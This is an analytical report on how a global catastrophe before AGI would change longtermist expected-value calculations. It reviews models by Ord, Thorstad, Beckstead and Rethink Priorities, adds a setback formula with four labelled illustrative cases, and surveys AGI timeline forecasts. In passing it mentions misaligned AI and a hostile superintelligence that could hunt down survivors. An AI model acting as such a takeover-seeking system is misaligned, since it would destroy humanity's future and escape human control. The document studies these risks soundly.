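# How a global catastrophe before AGI would change the expected value of the long-term future

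## The standard calculation, which allows only survival or extinction

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal in deciding what to do now. Many longtermists hold that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else. Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The argument for putting it first rests on a calculation that an enormous amount of value may lie ahead and extinction would forfeit all of it, so even a small cut in the probability of extinction is worth a lot. People who do this calculation usually assume that humanity either dies out or passes once through a dangerous period and is safe from then on.

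A third possibility, which has had much less attention, is that a nuclear war, a pandemic or some other disaster might kill a large share of humanity and set technology back by years, decades or centuries, but leave survivors. This is a setback, and recovery means that the survivors regain today's level of technology, which doesn't guarantee a good long-term future. The timing of a setback matters because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Many people who worry about existential risk regard AGI as both the largest danger ahead and the most likely way out of danger. A disaster that postpones AGI and leaves a different society to build it could therefore raise or lower the odds of a good long-term future.

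Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of 50 lives, which is more than saving 40 for certain. For humanity's future, each outcome is an entire possible history. In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Sittler (2018) multiplies three quantities for each period and sums the results: the probability that humanity survives to that period, the number of morally relevant beings alive then, and the average value of their lives. Adding up welfare like this is itself a moral position, and people who reject it may see much less at stake in extinction.

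Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but others could be about as bad. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the examples of a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population survives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. The second example closely resembles a setback. The death toll could be the same in both, but after a setback the survivors' descendants eventually rebuild advanced civilisation.

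### Parfit's comparison

Much of this reasoning draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. No one disputes that each is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would say the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was very much greater.

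With about eight billion people alive, the step from peace to the 99% war would kill some 7.9 billion, and the step from there to extinction would kill another 80 million. The second step can be the greater loss only if the people who would have lived later also count. Survivors of the 99% war would have descendants, perhaps for a billion years, while extinction would leave none.

Parfit's comparison assumes that humanity would recover from a war that killed 99% of people. *High risk, low reward* (David Thorstad, 2023) retells it with a war from which humanity needs centuries to recover, and Thorstad's Oxford blog post of the same name adds that civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt". If the survivors never rebuilt, most of the later people would be missing in the 99% case too, and the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying would shrink. Whether they would rebuild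 is an empirical question, and there is separate evidence on it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that for risk-neutral utilitarians who add up welfare, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", as *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recounts. He also proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: when acting for the impartial good, maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule does not mention how good the surviving future is, and it gives weight to lesser disasters only where they lead to existential ones. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) brought these ideas to a wide readership. Ord similarly says that setbacks will not be permanent unless they destroy humanity's ability to recover, in a passage quoted by David Bernard of the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

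This reasoning makes sense if possible futures fall into two clumps, one nearly worthless and one very good, with little in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and argues against it with cases like this one. Suppose a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. The government is the better choice under Maxipok, but it lowers expected value, because a 99% chance of a full future is worth more than a guaranteed future with 95% of that value. The priority given to preventing extinction therefore depends on how the value of possible futures is distributed, and a civilisation rebuilt after a collapse might not fit neatly into either clump.

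### A constant risk in every century

The simplest formula for the two-clump picture uses two variables. Let V be the value of the long-term future if humanity avoids existential catastrophe and suffers no setback on the way, and let T be the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens. The expected value of the future is then (1−T)·V. If V is immense, a tiny reduction in T adds more expected value than any ordinary good deed.

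Sittler, following Ord, calls this the trivial model and finds it close to useless. It assigns no value to partial success, such as a civilisation that flourishes for a thousand centuries and then dies out. The total risk, T, is also very hard to estimate and easy to confuse with the risk in the present century, which is the only part that people alive now can do much about.

Ord's remedy, in an unpublished note, was to calculate the value of the future century by century. Sittler built on the note in the 2018 manuscript, which later writers cite under the name Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad (2022) extended the work and supplied proofs in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, R, and that nothing of value follows extinction.

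A century adds its v only if humanity survives it. The first does so with probability 1−R, the second with probability (1−R)², and so on, which gives a geometric series:

v(1−R) + v(1−R)² + v(1−R)³ + … = v(1−R)/R

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v. A higher risk makes the future worth less because it shortens the time humanity can expect to survive.

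The surprise comes with the value of making this century safer. Suppose some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by f·R. What humanity wins by getting through is the century itself plus everything after it, v + v(1−R)/R, which simplifies to v/R. Multiply the extra chance by the prize and R cancels:

f·R × v/R = f·v

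If R = 20% and f = 10%, the risk this century falls from 20% to 18%. The chance of survival rises by two percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If the risk starts at 2%, the same proportional cut lowers it to 1.8%. The chance of survival then rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and in this model the two effects offset each other exactly. Eliminating this century's risk would gain v, the value of one extra century, and no action confined to this century can gain more.

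That ceiling is low by longtermist standards. Thorstad points out that an action which cuts this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more. Ord had already seen the difficulty. Either risk is high and there is not much future to come, or risk is low and nobody can reduce it by much in absolute terms, and "there is no sweet spot between these extremes". He did not think the result absurd, though. Halving this century's risk might mean giving up new technologies or living under much stronger surveillance, and an expected half-century of civilisation seemed to him about the right return for that effort.

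Halving a risk of 20% may be harder than halving a risk of 2%, so one might compare reductions in percentage points instead. By that measure, reducing the higher risk is worth less. Cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point gains 0.05v, while cutting a 2% risk by one point gains 0.5v, because survival is worth ten times as much in the safer world.

Thorstad tries other ways to repair the calculation. Because future centuries may be better or more populous than this one, he lets the value of each century grow, first in proportion to time and then in proportion to time squared. He also considers an action that lowers the risk by the same fraction in every century forever, which no known policy could do.

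| Version of the model | Gain from a 10% cut, R = 20% | Gain from a 10% cut, R = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal centuries, one-century cut | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Equal centuries, permanent cut | 0.56v | 56v |

Only the right-hand column contains any large numbers. This is awkward because people who call existential risk reduction overwhelmingly important also tend to think the risk is high. Ord, for example, puts existential risk over the century at one in six.

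### The time of perils

The one repair that works is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds gaining the power to destroy themselves, with some learning to control it and the rest perishing. The lasting state of very low risk that would follow is called existential security.

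If the perils last only for this century, with R = 20% as before, and the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century, then by the same series as above, a humanity that survives this century can expect a future worth 10,000v, including this century. The chance of surviving is 80%, so the expected value of the future is 8,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises that chance to 82% and the expected value to 8,200v, a gain of 200v. The same action gained 0.1v under constant risk, so assuming that risk falls after this century makes the action 2,000 times as valuable.

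Thorstad gives the formula for a perilous period of any length. If it lasts N centuries and the safe future beyond is worth S, a cut by the fraction f in this century's risk gains

f·v·[1 − (1−R)^N] + f·R·(1−R)^(N−1)·S

The first part never exceeds v, so any large gain has to come from the second, which shrinks quickly as N grows because humanity must also survive all the other perilous centuries. With a later risk of 0.01%, the gain is 160v for two centuries of peril, 82v for five, about 27v for ten, 3v for twenty and 0.1v for fifty. (Thorstad's prose gives the 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table both give it for 0.01%, and only 16v for 0.1%.) In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad compares this to someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend, with a long life to follow. That person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily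 risk lasted a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

So anyone who thinks present risk is high can assign astronomical value to reducing it only if they also expect a short period of peril followed by centuries of extreme safety. Thorstad doubts that risk will follow this pattern. He argues that people who rate the risk as high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. Without some account of how humanity learns to manage that technology, the natural forecast is that risk will stay high or rise. He examines three such accounts.

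Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad objects that they say little about what would cause this or how it would reduce risk by so much, and he estimates how much one change, greater unity, could help. Several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so if their governments made decisions for everyone alive instead of a single nation, they would be protecting at most twenty times as many people. That would be a real improvement, but it is orders of magnitude smaller than the argument needs.

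Thorstad is more impressed by Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model. The model divides the economy into a sector that makes consumption goods, whose output raises risk, and a sector that makes safety, whose output lowers it. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and their survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well moves workers and researchers into safety. Under suitable conditions, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero fast enough to leave a fair chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad replies that the risks that most alarm people, such as engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, come from technology rather than consumption, and that Aschenbrenner's proofs may not hold if the model is changed to reflect this. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technique for deflecting asteroids away from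 Earth could also send one towards it. Real societies also don't allocate their resources well, because safety from extinction benefits every country and each would prefer that another paid for it.

The remaining account relies on space settlement, which would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at about one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risk. A hostile superintelligence able to take over the Earth would be unlikely to spare a few colonists on Mars.

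The list omits the possibility that AI ends the danger. Thorstad mentions the idea in a footnote but leaves it aside as too large for the paper. In a forum post of August 2022 with the same title as the working paper, he limits his verdict to arguments that do not appeal to AI. Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis have strongly criticized this omission. When Riley Harris published a summary of the paper, one reader complained that AGI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another answered that a single paper cannot settle everything, and that showing how much depends on the hypothesis was enough of a contribution. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, says the omission puts "a big asterisk" on his argument. The complaint is fair with respect to the hypothesis itself, but it does not affect the arithmetic.

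In a passage that Rethink Priorities quote, the researcher Carl Shulman says he thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe approaches zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. This is partly because aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, would block threats from misaligned AI and many other threats. He also argues that this need not be certain, because a 50% chance of reaching a robust state would only halve the expected gain, from 200v to about 100v. His own guess is that the long-run risk is around one in a million per century, which would raise the gain from 200v to 20,000v.

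Another reply is to reject the constant rate itself. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly certain either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they will not. Anyone who assumes a constant risk is committed to such near-certainty. A billion years is ten million centuries, and if the risk is one in a million per century, the probability of surviving that long is about 1 in 22,000. Sittler finds the appeal to intuition less convincing and considers the causes of extinction instead. If there are only a few, long survival would be evidence that humanity had neutralised them, and risk should fall. But if new technologies keep arriving, each with an independent chance of causing extinction, we should expect the probability of surviving ten million centuries to be low.

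Uncertainty about the rate of extinction, R, lengthens the expected future, because humanity would probably last a very long time if R were low. But it doesn't raise the expected gain from reducing this century's risk, as long as R is the same in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains f·v at every possible value of R, and so f·v on average. The expected gain is large only if we give some credence to the time of perils hypothesis, in which risk is high now and will be much lower later.

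Bernard, writing for Rethink Priorities, identified 18 premises that the AI version of the hypothesis might need. They include the claims that aligned AI will be able to deal with the other existential risks, that it will stay aligned indefinitely, that no bad actor will ever control it, and that the resulting future will be good. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a probability of 75%, the hypothesis would have a probability of 0.56%. Bernard warns against relying on that figure, since some premises may be unnecessary and many are probably correlated, but he thinks a low credence is reasonable. A low credence may still be enough to raise the expected value substantially. A 0.56% chance of a 200v gain is worth about 1.1v, eleven times the constant-risk answer, and with Shulman's long-run risk it is worth over 100v. Bernard leaves open the decision-theoretic question of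 whether such a small probability should govern the decision.

In a 2025 forum thread, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David Thorstad's criticisms*, one participant argued that most ways of lowering near-term extinction risk would only postpone extinction slightly and would barely change the chance of ever reaching safety. Thorstad's formula cannot represent this, because it assumes that if humanity survives one century, its odds in the next do not depend on how narrowly it survived.

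### Shorter periods, changing risks, growing value

The original model measures time in centuries, which is too coarse for a technology that might arrive within years. In Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, Arvo Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model to address this and several other limits. He lists six assumptions in the original: every century has equal value, every century has equal risk, there is no value after extinction, interventions cut risk by a fraction, those cuts last one century, and time is never divided into units shorter than a century. He drops four of these. His model measures time in years, and risk can stay constant, decay over time, or spike during one or more "great filters", periods of unusually high danger. The time of perils is the case with a single filter. Value can stay level, grow as the first, second or third power of time, or rise along an S-shaped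 curve towards a cap. Combining these options for risk and value gives twenty scenarios.

His worked example assumes a universe that lasts 10,000 years, with an annual risk of 0.22% for the first hundred years and 0.01% after that. The risk over the first century compounds to about 20%. Under these assumptions, an action that halves the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the world at its present value.

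Five years is a short span, and Muñoz Morán emphasizes persistence, the length of time an action keeps working. A law restricting AI might last until the next change of government, while a shield against asteroids might last thousands of years. He suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than fifty years. Even with persistence capped at fifty years, the value of cutting risk by a hundredth of one percent ranges from a ten-thousandth of a year's value, if risk and value are constant, to two billion years' worth, if there is a time of perils and value grows as the cube of time. The upper figure is not a reliable forecast, because it depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. In the time of perils scenario, switching from constant value to cubic growth multiplies the result by about eleven million. Adding a second great filter reduces the result by only about a quarter under his default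 settings.

An objection to those defaults in the comments also applies to Thorstad's tables. A floor of 0.01% per year leaves a chance of about 1 in 10^43 of surviving another million years, which amounts to assuming that no advanced civilisation can last. Muñoz Morán agreed that readers should not anchor on his parameters. He also proved that, in the scenarios he studied, a risk floor above zero keeps the expected value of the future finite.

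### What becomes of a war that kills 99%

Muñoz Morán kept two of the six assumptions. He regards one of them, that nothing of value follows extinction, as so central that relaxing it would mean a different approach altogether. The calculation pairs this assumption with only two possible outcomes in each period. Either the world ends and all later value is zero, or it continues to the next period and the calculation counts that period's value in full.

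The standard calculation has to count Parfit's middle outcome as either survival or extinction. Take the version in which the perils last for this century and the later risk is 0.01% per century, and suppose that a nuclear war in 2060 kills 7.9 billion people. Eighty million remain, so the model counts this as survival. The century still adds its full value, v, and the long safe future still begins in 2100, so the war doesn't reduce the calculated value of the future at all. A modeller could subtract the value of the ruined century and of nine more while the survivors rebuild, but this would remove only 10v from a future worth 10,000v, or 0.1%, because the safe centuries would still follow. The model doesn't let the war change how dangerous the following period is, how long it lasts, or whether the survivors ever develop the technology that was supposed to make them safe.

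If the survivors never rebuild, the same war falls in the other branch under Greaves's definition, as an existential catastrophe that destroys nearly all the value of the future. The long-run loss is therefore either close to zero or close to total, depending on whether the survivors recover, and the model has no term for recovery. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that he does not separate extinction from other catastrophes, and he expects that doing so would not make reducing existential risk look more important. Rethink Priorities lists "partial catastrophes" among the things still to add.

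## Adding one catastrophe before AGI to the calculation

Some years before these models, Nick Beckstead argued that longtermists should worry about disasters that leave survivors. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) explained why his employer, the Open Philanthropy Project (a large American funder, now Coefficient Giving), worked on pandemics, geomagnetic storms and other threats that would probably not kill everyone. He was willing to assume that the very long-term future matters more than anything else, and he asked whether that was a reason to concentrate on extinction.

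He sorts disasters by how many people they kill. A Level 1 event is a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic. A Level 2 event ends in human extinction, such as a pandemic engineered to kill everybody. He avoids the term "existential risk" here because the dispute is over whether a Level 1 event could be an existential catastrophe.

People with what Beckstead calls a Level 2 focus put almost all their effort into preventing extinction because they think humanity would recover from anything less. He associates this view with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two research groups that worked on existential risk. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, who pointed out that people in well-stocked bunkers could survive most disasters, but a hostile superintelligence could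 go looking for them. Beckstead recommends a dual focus, which means working on both levels, because Level 1 events also pose a substantial threat to the long-term future.

Beckstead compared the two levels of catastrophe by multiplying the probability of each by the loss it would cause. For every threat he knew of, except perhaps AI, he thought a Level 1 event, which disrupts global civilisation, was much more likely than a Level 2 event, which causes extinction. A nuclear war, for instance, is far more likely to wreck global civilisation than to cause a nuclear winter that nobody survives. He thought civilisation would probably recover from a Level 1 event, but he wasn't sure. If Level 1 events were fifty times as likely as extinction and one in fifty of them ruined the long-term future, the two levels would do equal damage in expectation. Beckstead gave no numbers for his own estimate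 and said only that the two totals are "in the same rough ballpark".

Beckstead doubts recovery largely because so little is known about what caused modern progress. The advances in science, technology and social freedoms over the last few centuries are unprecedented, and historians disagree about why they happened. The historian David Christian told him that a species able to pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations was more or less bound to start using fossil fuels eventually. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told him that the industrial revolution needed an unusual scientific culture, and that without it no other country would ever have developed antibiotics or digital computers. Past disasters don't settle whether civilization would recover either. By the estimates Beckstead cites, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed at most about 5% of the world's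 people. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it struck in the 1340s, before the rapid progress began.

Beckstead compares the situation to that of an inexperienced gardener who wants a sapling to become a great redwood but has no idea how saplings work. Even if the gardener knew that cutting off 40% of its branches wouldn't kill it, they could hardly be confident that it would still reach its full height.

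### How much lasting harm the argument needs

The sapling example gives good reason to doubt that recovery is certain, but Beckstead's conclusion depends on how large that doubt should be. Let L be the long-run loss from a disaster that people survive, as a fraction of the loss from extinction. L is 0 if the disaster makes no lasting difference and 1 if it is as bad as extinction. Level 1 events matter as much as Level 2 events when the probability of a Level 1 event multiplied by L equals the probability of extinction.

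A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a rough check. It asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting shorter-range events, about disasters up to 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. The median forecasts below come from a summary by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Extinction here includes a fall in the population to below 5,000.

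| Threat and forecasters | Over 10% of people die | Extinction | L needed for the two levels to matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 33% |

To get the last column, subtract the chance of extinction from the chance of any disaster on this scale, which leaves the chance of one that people survive, and divide the chance of extinction by the result. (Medians don't subtract exactly, so the column is approximate.)

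For nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, Beckstead's conclusion would hold if the average survivable disaster did just 2% as much long-run harm as extinction. For AI the figure would have to be 22% or 33%, so he was right to treat AI as a possible exception. The required L is higher under older estimates. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) reproduces the results of a 2008 survey in which the median chance of nuclear wars killing over a billion people was 10% and the median chance of their causing extinction was 1%, which raises L to 11%. For the biggest engineered pandemic, the medians were 10% and 2%, which raises L to 25%.

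Even 2% may be a higher estimate than it seems, because it averages disasters of very different sizes. The table counts a war that kills a tenth of humanity the same way as one that kills 99%, and the smaller war is presumably much more likely. Civilisation might often fail to recover from the larger war, but the average could still be under 2% if most Level 1 events had no lasting effect. Some might not even be setbacks, since Beckstead defines his levels by deaths and not by lost technology. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, but it also led to the Manhattan Project, which the Center on Long-Term Risk gives as an example of war speeding up technology.

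The average could also be higher. In a forum thread about Beckstead's post *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, Jim Terry suggests that a Level 1 event might provoke a Level 2 event. If one country used a biological weapon, another might develop a more powerful one or build a military AI to defend itself. Terry thinks this is moderately likely and wonders why Beckstead didn't discuss it.

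A more serious limitation is that Beckstead mostly compares the two levels within each threat. Someone choosing between work on nuclear war and work on AI has to compare a 3.9% chance of a survivable nuclear disaster with the whole risk of extinction from AI. The expected long-term losses are equal if L is about 10% by the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk, or 76% by the AI experts' estimate. Some people who work on AI put the risk much higher. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. At that level, AI would contribute more to the total risk than a survivable nuclear disaster, even if the disaster were as harmful in the long run as extinction.

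AI also complicates the sapling analogy. The gardener assumes that an undamaged sapling will grow into a redwood. But if no disaster interrupts humanity, it will build AGI, which it may not survive. How much harm a setback does therefore depends on what would have happened without it.

### The expected value with one setback

This report combines these considerations in a short formula, which is its own simplification and not a model from the literature. The formula ignores extinction before AGI and allows at most one setback.

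Let c be the probability that a setback comes before AGI. If no setback comes, humanity builds AGI and faces a probability a of an existential catastrophe from it. The future is worth V if humanity avoids that catastrophe and nothing otherwise. The case without a setback therefore adds (1−c)(1−a)V to the expected value.

If a setback does come, the survivors eventually reach AGI with probability r. They might not, for several reasons. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, describe survivors who live on in small numbers and later die out, who never regain industry or even farming, or who suffer a further catastrophe. All of these lower r. A society that does reach AGI faces an existential risk from it, b, which may be higher or lower than a. If that society succeeds, its future is worth k times V, where k is below 1 if the rebuilt civilisation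 is less good than the one it replaced. This branch adds c·r(1−b)kV, so the total is

Expected value = V[(1−c)(1−a) + c·r(1−b)k]

If c is zero, the second part is also zero, and the expected value is (1−a)V. This is the simplest version of the standard calculation, in which AI is the only danger.

The same variables give a formula for L. Without a setback, the future is worth (1−a)V. Extinction would forfeit all of that, but no more, because humanity might have lost the rest to AI anyway. A setback would leave a future worth r(1−b)kV. The loss from a setback, as a fraction of the loss from extinction, is therefore

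L = 1 − r(1−b)k/(1−a)

Parfit's nuclear war that kills 99% of people no longer has to count as either survival or extinction. The value of the future after such a war can fall anywhere between the two, depending on what the survivors' descendants do.

### Four cases

Four made-up cases show how much the result depends on these variables. The evidence for each variable is a separate question. In each case, r = 0.95, so the survivors have a one in twenty chance of never reaching AGI.

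| Case | a | b | k | Future without a setback | Future after a setback | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Later society does equally well | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.90V | 0.855V | 5% |
| 2. Later society does worse | 10% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.90V | 0.684V | 24% |
| 3. Later society is far more careful | 10% | 2% | 1 | 0.90V | 0.931V | −3% |
| 4. AI risk is high, then a little lower | 50% | 40% | 1 | 0.50V | 0.57V | −14% |

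In case 1, the only lasting harm is the chance of never recovering, and a setback is a twentieth as bad as extinction. Someone with a Level 2 focus probably has something like this in mind.

Case 2 keeps the same chance of recovery but makes the later society somewhat worse at handling AGI and somewhat worse to live in. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives reasons to expect both. Disasters make war more likely, war encourages countries to race for AGI, and present-day society is unusually humane by historical standards. Neither change is large, but together they make L almost five times as high. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of an action into the change in the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and the change in the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The same division works for case 2. The probability of success falls from 90% to 76%, which reduces expected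 value by 0.14V, and the lower value of success reduces it by another 0.076V.

Some futures might be worse than no future at all, and the formula can represent them only if k can be negative. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which focuses on preventing suffering, speculates that a future shaped by a race for AGI might be 10% to 1,000% worse than a cautious one. If the later society's success did more harm than good, L would exceed 1, and a setback would be worse than extinction.

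In cases 3 and 4, L is negative, so the expected long-run future is better after a setback than without one. This can happen because a setback both lowers humanity's chance of ever reaching AGI and changes which society builds it. If the later society is sufficiently safer, the second effect outweighs the first.

How much safer the later society has to be depends on a, the present risk from AI. With r = 0.95 and k = 1, if the present risk is 10%, the later society would have to cut it almost in half, to 5.3%, before L reached zero. If the present risk is 50%, a fall to 47.4% is enough. If it is 5% or less, L can't be negative, because even perfectly safe AGI would gain no more than the 5% lost to the chance that the survivors never reach AGI. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore need only quite modest assumptions about the later society to conclude that a setback would be beneficial.

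Beckstead had heard similar arguments that a catastrophe might set industry back further than science and social progress, so that a more mature society would be in charge when advanced AI arrived. He thought this was possible but outweighed by the dangers. It is hard to prepare for a technology decades in advance, when nobody knows what work it will need, but the character of the people and institutions in charge will matter however the technology turns out. He expected a violent world under authoritarian leadership to be much worse at building AI safely.

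A negative L does not justify allowing a catastrophe. The formula counts only the long-run future and leaves out the deaths themselves, which could run to billions. The sign in case 3 also depends on b being 2% and not 6%, and nobody can estimate the risks taken by an unknown future society that precisely. This problem remains even for someone who adds up welfare and believes V is so large that no death toll could change the sign. Any benefit a delay might bring could also be gained without killing anyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests international agreements to regulate AI or cap computing power, which would give humanity more time to think before AGI.

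### What one percentage point is worth

No policy is likely to remove all the risk from AI or rule out every setback, so it is more useful to compare small changes. Suppose that some piece of AI safety work lowers a by one percentage point. The gain is

0.01(1−c)V

The gain is multiplied by 1−c because the work helps only if there is no setback. After a setback, the society it was meant to protect never reaches AGI. If c is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gain is 0.9% of V in all four cases.

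The gain could be somewhat larger if the survivors' descendants still have the research and can use it, because b would then fall as well. Lowering b by one percentage point adds 0.01·c·r·k·V, which in case 1 raises the total gain from 0.9% to 0.995% of V.

Now suppose instead that a policy lowers c by one point. In one future out of a hundred, it replaces a setback with an uninterrupted run to AGI, and the gain is the difference between the two:

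0.01·L(1−a)V

This comes to 0.045% of V in case 1 and 0.216% in case 2. In cases 3 and 4 it is slightly negative, at −0.031% and −0.07%. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point is therefore worth twenty times as much as reducing the risk of a setback by one point in case 1, and about four times as much in case 2. With a and c both at 10%, the two would be worth the same only if a setback were as bad as extinction.

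These ratios don't account for the cost of lowering c or a by one point. If the same money could lower c by five points or a by one, preventing setbacks would do more good in case 2, gaining 1.08% of V compared with 0.9% for lowering a. In case 1, preventing setbacks would still gain far less than lowering a.

In the simple analysis, where c = 0, lowering a by one percentage point is worth 1% of V. Allowing for a 10% chance of a setback reduces that to 0.9%, which would hardly change anyone's priorities. The larger error is that the simple analysis leaves out setbacks, so it assigns no value to preventing them, whether L is 5%, 24% or higher.

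A higher risk from AI also makes a setback less harmful. If the later society's future is worth 0.684V, as in case 2, a setback reduces expected value by 0.216V when the present society's risk, a, is 10%, and by 0.066V when a is 25%. Above 31.6%, a setback causes no long-run loss and begins to look like a gain. The loss also shrinks when both societies face the same risk and that risk rises. With k = 1 and L = 5%, it falls from 0.045V when a and b are both 10% to 0.025V when both are 50%. Similarly, in the constant-risk model, a more dangerous world had less future to save. Setbacks matter more only when b rises on its own.

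The calculation so far assumes that a and V are the same whether or not the world ever came close to a setback, which may be a mistake. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, argues that the future may be worth more or less than average if someone has just averted a particular disaster. An asteroid could strike any kind of civilisation, so deflecting one saves an average world. Preventing a nuclear war disproportionately saves worlds in which people are inclined to fight one, and those people may also handle other things badly. One reader objected that many wars could start by accident and would be little evidence of how violent people are.

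The effect could be large. Suppose that in worlds on the brink of nuclear war, the risk from AI is 30% instead of 10%. With the same later society as in case 2, averting the war would save only 0.016V instead of 0.216V. But that assumes the survivors' descendants are no more reckless than they would have been otherwise. If the recklessness comes from human nature and not from the governments of the day, they will have inherited it. If b also rises to 40%, averting the war saves 0.187V, almost as much as the original 0.216V.

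## How likely is a major catastrophe before AGI?

The four cases used a 10% chance, c, that a setback comes before AGI. A better estimate needs two numbers: the chance of such a catastrophe in any one year and the number of years left before AGI. If the annual chance is 0.5%, humanity gets through one year with probability 99.5% and through three years with probability 0.995³, or about 98.5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in those three years is the remaining 1.5%. In general,

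c = 1 − (1 − annual rate)^years

Over 25 years, the same annual rate gives 11.8%.

| Annual rate | 3 years | 10 years | 25 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 33.1% |

For c to be 10%, the annual rate would have to be about 0.42% if AGI is 25 years away, or 3.5% if it is three years away.

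### The years left before AGI

Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, which Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives as 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

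His co-founder Shane Legg forecasts an easier milestone, minimal AGI, which he defines as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 Legg was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. If it arrives in 2028, full AGI would, by his estimate, follow between 2031 and 2034.

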